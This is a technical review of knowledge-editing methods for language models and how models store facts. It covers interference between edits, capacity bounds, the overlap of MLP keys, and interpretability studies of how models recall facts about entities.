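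These results also depend heavily on how an editor applies its changes. In Yu and colleagues' batch-editing tests, MEMIT reached an efficacy of 94.6% after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it collapsed with the same number of edits from the same dataset, made in rounds. The two studies may differ in other settings, but overlap between the original keys is unlikely to explain the difference, because dividing edits into rounds does not change that overlap. A more likely reason is that MEMIT can account for all the keys in a batch together, whereas an editor that keeps C fixed does nothing in later rounds to protect earlier edits.

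### Editors that survive hundreds of thousands of edits

Some recent editors still work after far more edits than it takes for ROME and MEMIT to fail. *More Edits, More Stable* compares several of them, including UltraEdit and the paper's own StableEdit. The table shows scores for GPT-J after 20,000 ZsRE edits, made in batches of 100.

| Editor | Edited facts | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.2 | 27.3 |
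| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 50.2 | 12.5 |
| UltraEdit | 78.0 | 27.1 |
| StableEdit | 82.1 | 31.5 |

After 500,000 edits to GPT-J from another dataset, WikiBigEdit, StableEdit still scored 71.5 on edited facts and 52.8 on unrelated ones. The unedited model had scored 32.6 on the unrelated facts. Editing probably did not improve the model's knowledge of them that much. It may have taught the model the dataset's answer style, in which case the model could have lost some of these facts even though its score rose.

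UltraEdit and StableEdit share a step that the paper calls lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the editor takes the key and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which shows how the value should change. It rescales both using averages and variances collected over all edits so far. It then finds an update that produces the desired changes at the batch's keys while keeping the weight change small. For a single edit, the share that reaches another fact is

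(kᵢ · kⱼ) / ‖kᵢ‖²

which is p with the identity matrix in place of C. The published overlap matrices therefore do not directly describe what these editors do.

The paper proves that the updates have bounded expected size and that updates for unrelated facts become orthogonal on average. The proof assumes that the edits are independent draws from one distribution, that gradients change smoothly with the weights, and that the distribution of gradients drifts less and less over time. It also requires limits on the variances and on rare extreme values. The researchers could not check the drift directly, but their running estimates settled quickly.

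Two single-fact updates can be orthogonal even when their keys are identical. The inner product of the updates is the dot product of their changes in value times the dot product of their key-side vectors, so it is zero if either factor is zero. If the keys are identical and the changes in value are orthogonal, the later edit still moves the earlier fact's value by the full change, but in a perpendicular direction. The total can also grow without bound even when each update is bounded, because n orthogonal updates of equal size add up to √n times the size of one. The theorem helps explain why interference grows slowly, but it does not show that interference disappears.

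The paper's ablation test also doesn't show that normalisation protects facts from interference by overlapping edits, although it clearly shows that StableEdit needs normalisation. After 20,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Mistral-7B, StableEdit scored 78.9 on the edited facts with normalisation and 39.13 without it, which the paper calls a collapse. But the unedited model had scored 39.14, and the scores without normalisation for paraphrases and unrelated facts were also within 0.03 points of the unedited model's. These edits had almost no effect, probably because they were too small.

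Even these editors may not prevent gradual loss. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B with existing methods for long series of edits. They report that the model's retention of general knowledge and earlier edits began to decline significantly after 5,000 edits. Their own method chooses which layers to change for each fact. It improves on RLEdit, another editor that uses normalisation, by an average of 8.48% while changing half as many layers.

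The success of some editors over long runs of edits still weakens the claim that overlap is the fundamental reason for failure. The keys in the lowest edited layer overlap as much after 500,000 edits as before. With those overlaps, MEMIT makes GPT-J unusable but StableEdit does not, so nonzero overlap is not enough to cause collapse. The size and direction of the edits and the way the editor chooses its weight changes also matter.

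### A theorem about local and general edits

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, argues that no editor can avoid interference completely. Suppose a layer stores N features in d dimensions, with a ratio α = N/d greater than 1. The keys have length 1, and the cosine between any two is at most c/√d in absolute value. The theorem states that if an edit makes one key return exactly its new value, the value of a randomly chosen other feature changes on average by at least

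(c/√d) × (1 − 1/α) × ‖v′ − v‖

where v and v′ are the edited feature's old and new values. The main idea is to count conditions. Leaving all other values unchanged places N − 1 conditions on each row of the weight update, but only d − 1 numbers per row are free once the edit itself is fixed.

The qualitative conclusion that editing one fact disturbs others is right whenever the edited key is a weighted sum of the other keys, which is normal when keys outnumber dimensions. The exact bound is less secure because a minimum amount of damage requires a limit on how small the overlaps can be, and the assumption only limits how large they can be. The proof uses the typical overlap as the minimum. If the keys are spread evenly in all directions, though, the root-mean-square disturbance is at least the Welch bound times the length of the edit.

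Guo also derives a budget for the number of edits, K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α)), where η is the length of an edit and τ the total disturbance the model can tolerate. For Llama-2-7B the result is about 13 edits, after which the thesis recommends retraining. There are several reasons to doubt this number:

- The formula adds disturbances in proportion to the number of edits, but the proof says that their variance grows in that proportion. Using that variance, the budget would be about 85 edits and would grow with d instead of √d.
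- Guo chose τ = 0.1 because larger disturbances measurably reduced the model's retention of facts, so the agreement with observed retention in Llama-2 is partly built in. Values of τ from 0.05 to 0.15 give budgets from 6 to 19.
- The calculation uses d = 4,096 and α = 2.1, which implies about 8,600 features. But 4,096 is the width of the residual stream. ROME's keys have 11,008 entries in this model, so 8,600 of them could all be orthogonal.

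The experiments in the thesis measured how many of 5,000 TriviaQA facts Llama-2-7B retained after editing. With ROME, it retained 90.8% after 10 edits, 84.1% after 15 and 58.1% after 50. For MEMIT, which spreads each edit over three layers, the formula predicts a budget of 38 edits, but retention had already fallen to 90.4% after 15 and 83.7% after 25.

The theorem rules out only edits with no side effects at all, so long-run editors are consistent with it. They show, however, that 13 edits is not a general limit on useful editing. The trade-off also appears outside factual recall. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned models to correct their reasoning in propositional logic and found that settings that made an edit more general also made it less local.

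### Testing the prediction pair by pair

For a single exact edit, the link between overlap and the change in another fact's value at the edited layer is mathematically certain. There is good evidence that edits to facts with nearly identical keys interfere with each other. No published experiment appears to have tested whether p predicts which facts about other subjects a model will lose.

Such a test should not rely on p alone, because the harm also depends on how the edit changes the value. For a small edit to fact i, the change in the log-probability of fact j's correct answer is approximately

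p(i,j) × (gⱼ · δᵢ)

where gⱼ is the gradient of that log-probability with respect to fact j's value. The formula ignores the edited matrix's effect on the other tokens in fact j's prompt.

The following experiment would test both predictors in a layer that editors actually use, such as layer 5 of GPT-J:

1. Choose 480 facts with different subjects that the model knows, and compute P from at least 100d reference tokens. Record how strongly the model prefers each correct answer.
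2. Edit 200 of the facts one at a time with a version of ROME that uses the same key throughout, restoring the original weights after each edit. Test the other 479 facts each time, which gives 95,800 ordered pairs.
3. Add extra pairs with large positive and large negative overlaps, because random pairs will contain few of them. Match them with low-overlap pairs that have the same relation, last token and type of answer.
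4. Use part of the facts to fit the relation between overlap and damage, and the rest to test it. Compare p and the gradient formula with raw cosine and with the similarity of the facts' text. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) checks only the facts most similar to an edit, which saves time in practice, but this test needs dissimilar facts too.
5. Repeat some edits under an added condition that the value for one chosen key must not change. If overlap causes the damage, that fact should recover, while similar facts without this protection should not. Repeat others with the edit active only at the last token of each subject, to measure how much damage comes from other tokens.
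6. Make 1,000 edits in a row, in several random orders, and check whether the facts with the largest predicted disturbance are lost first. Plot the disturbance against the number of edits on logarithmic axes. A slope of 0.5 would indicate independent edits, and a slope of 1 would indicate aligned ones.

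## What overlap between keys says about how knowledge is stored

The overlap between two keys determines how much an edit to one fact changes the other's value. It is a much weaker guide to how well an unedited model stores the two facts, because a model recalls a fact correctly whenever the right answer scores higher than every other answer. Recall can be free of errors even when keys overlap heavily, and it can fail with the same keys once some of the facts share a value.

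### Signal and crosstalk

Garcia and colleagues split the margin, which is the right value's lead over a rival, into signal and crosstalk. Let fact i have the value vᵢ, let vᵣ be a rival value, and let K(t,i) be the similarity between the keys of facts t and i. In a simple linear memory, this similarity is the dot product of the two keys. The margin is then

margin = K(i,i) (vᵢ − vᵣ) · vᵢ + the sum over all t ≠ i of K(t,i) (vᵢ − vᵣ) · vₜ

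The part before the plus sign is the signal, and the sum is the crosstalk. Every other fact contributes its overlap with fact i, multiplied by how much its own value favours the right answer over the rival. A fact whose value favours neither contributes nothing, however similar its key is.

Suppose twelve landmarks have keys of length 1 in two dimensions, spaced evenly around a circle. Each landmark is in a different city, and each city has its own entry in the value. Neighbouring keys are 30 degrees apart, so their overlap, or dot product, is 0.87. Given a landmark's key, the memory returns 1 for the correct city and at most 0.87 for any other, so it recalls all twelve facts with a margin of 0.13. Recall would also work with more keys on the circle, because the dot product of two different keys of length 1 is always less than 1.

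| Facts | Angle between neighbours | Largest overlap | Margin | Error in the key that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.69 | 36° |
| 12 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.13 | 15° |
| 100 | 3.6° | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.8° |

With the same twelve keys, different values can cause an error. If the Space Needle's two neighbours are both in Rome, the signal is still 1, but the crosstalk is −0.87 − 0.87 = −1.73. The margin over Rome falls to −0.73, so the memory places the Space Needle in Rome. This memory has the same overlap matrix as the earlier one, which made no errors.

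### An MLP layer as a kernel memory

In an MLP layer, the similarity that corresponds to K includes whitening. Garcia and colleagues take N inputs, record their keys kᵢ and the layer's outputs vᵢ, and average the outer products of the keys to get C. For any other input, with key k, the layer's output is then exactly

(1/N) × [v₁ K(1,k) + … + v_N K(N,k)], where K(i,k) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹k

This is a kernel memory, which returns a sum of stored values weighted by a similarity function, the kernel. Since vᵢ = Wkᵢ, the sum equals WCC⁻¹k = Wk. The kernel is also the numerator of the overlap coefficient, p(i,j) = K(i,j)/K(i,i), except that C here comes from the stored examples instead of Wikipedia text.

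In the formula, fact i's own term supplies a share K(i,i)/N of its value, which averages d/N, where d is the hidden width. The terms for all the other facts add up to exactly the rest. If a layer with the hidden width of GPT-J held 163,840 facts, a fact's own term would supply a tenth of its value on average, and its overlaps with other facts would supply nine tenths. In this description, overlap is part of how the layer produces its outputs, and removing it would destroy them.

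The theorem holds for any layer whose C has an inverse, including an untrained one, because it uses whatever outputs the layer produces. It describes the form of the memory and doesn't show that the layer has stored correct facts.

### How many facts a layer can hold

However the keys are arranged, the number of parameters in a layer limits how many facts it can store. If each of N facts can have any of M values, there are M^N possible sets of facts, and a layer that can store any of these sets needs a different parameter setting for each. With b bits per parameter, this takes at least N log₂(M)/b parameters. A million facts with a million possible values each need at least about 1.25 million 16-bit parameters.

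Garcia and colleagues built MLP layers from a formula, without training, whose parameter count grows at the same rate as this limit. Each hidden entry is the product of two random weighted sums of the input, and the output matrix is a sum of outer products. For inputs and values in random directions, the signal is about 1 and the crosstalk is at most a constant times √(N ln N / S), where S is the number of parameters. The margin therefore stays positive if S grows in proportion to N ln N. This means capacity grows as S/ln S, so a layer with ten million parameters can store about 8.6 times as many facts as a layer with one million. These figures assume exact parameters, and limited precision adds another logarithmic factor to the number of bits.

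Trained layers are still more efficient than constructed ones, and they may arrange their facts differently. The best layers that Garcia and colleagues constructed needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained layers to store the same number of facts.

In a forerunner of this work, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, used an encoder that maps each input to a short code and a linear decoder that expands the code into an output. They also found that the number of parameters a layer needs depends strongly on how its values are arranged. Their measure, decodability, looks for the output direction u that best separates each value from its closest rival, and then takes the worst case over all values:

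ρ = min over i of [ max over u of ( min over j ≠ i of (vᵢ − vⱼ) · u / (‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ ‖u‖) ) ]

The best output can differ from the value itself. Suppose two values are the numbers 1 and 2, and the correct one is 1. An output of 1 scores 1 for the first value and 2 for the second, so the memory returns the wrong one. An output of −1 scores −1 and −2, so the memory correctly returns 1.

Decodability explained more than 97% of the variation in the number of parameters needed, for both constructed and trained layers. The largest absolute cosine between any two values explained only about 44% for constructed layers and 10% for trained ones. These cosines measure overlap between values rather than keys, but the result is a reason to be cautious about judging any memory by its largest cosine.

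### Key crowding compared with kurtosis

Real keys and values are not spread evenly in all directions, so Garcia and colleagues extended their margin bound to arbitrary arrangements. Key crowding is the sum of a fact's squared overlaps with all other facts, taken for the worst fact:

E = max over i of the sum over all t ≠ i of K(t,i)²

Value crowding is the corresponding sum for the factors (vᵢ − vᵣ) · vₜ. Alignment measures whether the facts with the most similar keys also have values that favour the rival, as the Space Needle's two Roman neighbours do. For a given fact and rival, the crosstalk is the product of the square root of the fact's key crowding, the square root of its value crowding, and the cosine that measures alignment. Overlap between keys therefore causes no crosstalk if the value crowding or the cosine is zero.

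Halving every overlap cuts key crowding to a quarter but leaves kurtosis unchanged. The table gives illustrative values of both measures for the earlier mixture for layer 0 of GPT-J, with 128 facts and ordinary overlaps of about 0.01. Crowding here is the largest sum of squared off-diagonal entries in any row of P, which puts it on the same scale as the overlap coefficient.

| Collisions among 128 facts | Kurtosis | Crowding of the worst fact |
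|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.02 |
| One pair | 2,470 | 1.0 |
| Seven separate pairs | 930 | 1.0 |
| One pair, and four facts that all collide with one another | 930 | 3.0 |

Both of the last two samples contain 14 entries of 1, so kurtosis cannot distinguish them. Crowding does distinguish them, because some facts in the last sample collide with three others. But crowding depends only on the most crowded fact, so it is the same whether one pair of facts collides or seven pairs do.

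A sample of 128 facts can also mislead about the source of crowding. In a layer with the hidden width of GPT-J, a million keys in random directions would give each fact a crowding of about 61, and a collision would add only 1. Most of the total therefore comes from small overlaps that look harmless in a sample. If C were computed from the stored facts, each fact's crowding after whitening would be exactly N/‖uᵢ‖² − 1, where uᵢ is its whitened key, so the most crowded fact would be the one with the shortest whitened key.

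Garcia and colleagues tested their bound by squeezing the keys and values of 128 artificial facts towards one direction. The bound closely tracked the measured margins (R² of at least 0.95). They also took 500,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from the middle MLP layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Their constructed layers stored up to 16,384 of these pairs, and the number of parameters grew as predicted. But the pairs came from tokens of ordinary text, and the test did not examine how Qwen's own layer stores facts.

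### Why a positive margin is not enough

In the memory with 100 keys on a circle, every answer is correct, but an error of 1.8 degrees in the key is enough to change the answer. Attention inside a transformer slightly distorts the input, so recall there needs margins well above zero. In Garcia and colleagues' tests, attention had to pick out the name of a fact from meaningless tokens, and its errors grew with the number of these tokens.

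A second experiment shows how much the values matter. Garcia and colleagues trained MLP layers to recall who wrote each of 16,384 books, then inserted them into a one-layer transformer. A layer trained only to rank the right author highest was correct every time on its own, but the transformer that used it reached only about 90% accuracy. The transformer reached 99.8% with a layer trained to reproduce each author's full vector. Both layers had the same number of parameters and stored the same facts, so neither factor explains the gap. Dugan and colleagues also found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP layer can hold and how easily a transformer can use it.

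### An attempt to trace how a model recalls facts

These constructions show how a network could store facts. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how an existing model, Pythia-2.8B, stores facts about athletes. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, and began each prompt with an example about golf to avoid favouring any of the three sports.

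Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from the weights of one attention head reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%. For names of two tokens, the input to the lookup was close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. But the lookup itself, in MLP layers 2 to 6, cannot be linear, because a linear rule that recognises both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players must also accept at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

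The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise combinations of first name and surname in a single step, and then output everything the model knows about the athlete. Each neuron would serve several athletes, so the athletes would be in superposition. Google DeepMind found three kinds of evidence against this:

- Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers reduced performance, so later layers build on what earlier ones compute.
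- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.
- Many neurons that directly affected the answer received a combination that earlier layers had already computed.

The last result uses a measure called nonlinear excess, which is a neuron's activation for Michael Jordan, minus its activations for other Michaels and for other Jordans, plus its activation for people with neither name. The excess is 1 for a neuron that fires only for the full name (activations of 1, 0, 0 and 0) and 0 for one that only adds up evidence from the two names (2, 1, 1 and 0). In the median case, a neuron's own activation function produced only about 23% of its excess, and the rest came from earlier layers.

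The other hypothesis was "hash and lookup", in which early layers give every name a nearly orthogonal identifier, whether or not the person is known, and later layers look up the sport for that identifier. The evidence was mixed. As the hypothesis predicts, the outputs of most of these MLP layers were 60% to 70% of the way to losing the additive structure of the names. But a linear classifier could read the sport more accurately with each layer, with no clean break between hashing and lookup. Known names also produced MLP outputs with larger norms than unknown ones, even in early layers. The team ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis and found a looser version very hard to test.

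The team wrote that it had "mostly failed at the ambitious version" of its goal, which was to reverse-engineer the lookup. Its 1,500 facts were few compared with the roughly 51,000 neurons in the five layers, so many explanations could fit them. The team also expected even an MLP layer with random weights to hash names fairly well, so nearly orthogonal keys for different names are not evidence that a layer has stored anything about them.

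### Single neurons that identify a subject

The team did find one fairly interpretable neuron, in layer 5, which fired more for baseball players than for other athletes. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also fired on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or other entity. The causal evidence was strongest in Qwen2.5-7B. For 131 of 200 well-known entities, reversing the sign of one neuron's activation impaired recall about that entity without disrupting the model. The researchers also replaced names in questions with "X", gave that position an average entity's activations, and turned on one or a few of the right entity's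 neurons. The correct answer was then among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 1.8% when they turned on another entity's neuron. When the method worked, one neuron was nearly always enough. The researchers chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

Each such neuron is one entry of the key, so two keys can have a high cosine similarity and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two keys share 100 entries of size 1, and each also has an entry of size 3 that is zero in the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, but an output matrix that reads only the two distinctive entries can return completely different values for the two keys.

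Most spelling variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and so did variants of "FBI" and the name of Paris in several languages. Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons represent identities rather than particular tokens. But their list contains exceptions. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a top neuron, as do Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, much like the pairs that collide in GPT-J.

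### Handcrafted networks for recognising names

Small networks built by hand show how an MLP layer can recognise combinations of names with few neurons. Suppose a network must accept the names of eight athletes, such as Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, and reject mixtures such as Peyton Ruth. No two athletes share a first name or surname.

One solution uses six neurons. Each athlete is assigned three neurons, and each neuron is assigned to four athletes. A neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to one of its athletes and 1 if the surname does, then subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. It therefore fires only if the first name and the surname each belong to one of its athletes. A famous name activates three neurons, and a mixture of two athletes' names activates at most two, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. The keys of two athletes can share two of their three neurons, which gives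 a cosine of 0.67, but the network still makes no mistakes. With this design, 64 athletes need only 12 neurons.

Another solution needs only two neurons for any number of athletes. Each first name gets a different number, and the matching surname gets its negative, so a famous pair adds up to zero. One neuron fires if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative, and the network rejects the name if either fires. All famous athletes then have the same key, (0, 0), for which p is undefined. The network still answers every question correctly, although this layer does not distinguish Babe Ruth from Peyton Manning.

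Trained networks only partly match these designs. A six-neuron network trained on the eight names used some neurons as evidence for famous pairs, as in the first design, and others in pairs that cancel, as in the second. Two-neuron networks can learn to use only the cancelling method, though they need favourable starting values or careful training. It is unknown whether training ever produces the first design in pure form. Sparse codes do emerge on a related task, in which a layer of 50 neurons has to process 100 inputs separately. When training penalised large errors especially heavily, the network gave each input a code of five to seven neurons. With the usual squared error, it handled half of the inputs well and ignored the rest.

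### What overlap at one layer cannot show

An overlap matrix for one layer leaves out several things that determine whether a model recalls a fact. Most of them can be measured separately, but researchers have not applied all of those measurements to facts in trained language models.

| Not visible in key overlap | Separate measurement | Applied to facts in trained language models? |
|---|---|---|
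| Values, and how easily they can be confused | Decodability, value crowding and alignment | Not yet, only to artificial facts and to vectors from ordinary text |
| Storage in other layers | Restoring or removing the output of each layer | Yes |
| Attention's part in recall | Restoring or removing attention outputs, and the size of attention's errors | Yes for the interventions, only in small transformers for the errors |
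| Nonlinear lookup | Nonlinear excess | Yes, for athletes' sports |
| Whether the model knows the fact | Probability of the correct answer | Yes |

How much MLP and attention layers contribute to recalling facts varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated Meng and colleagues' damage-and-restore experiments in several models, one MLP or attention layer at a time. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP layers helped most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, restoring early attention layers had a large effect. Yet cutting off those attention layers barely reduced the effect, which seems to contradict the first result. Choe and colleagues then set the output of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were related to the subject.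 By this measure, attention layers again mattered more than MLP layers in the Qwen-based models.

Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store facts mainly in early attention. Their results also fit a more modest explanation, in which attention joins the parts of a name and MLP layers then retrieve the facts. Removing attention would then prevent recall even if attention stored no facts. This explanation would also fit more easily with the neurons that Yona and colleagues found in the MLP layers of a larger Qwen2.5 model. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that attention and MLP layers divide the work this way in twelve models when ordinary words are split into pieces. Attention passes on a signal from the earlier pieces, and an MLP layer combines it with the current piece. The paper leaves open whether names that always consist of several tokens work the same way.

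An overlap matrix can't show whether a model knows a fact about an athlete. The model computes a key for any name, even an invented athlete's, and the keys of a hundred invented athletes could be as close to orthogonal as those of a hundred famous ones. Researchers can test for knowledge without looking at keys by checking the model's answers, but a correct answer may be a guess. A model guessing at random among three sports would be correct for about 333 of 1,000 unknown athletes, so Google DeepMind also required the correct answer to have a probability above 50%.
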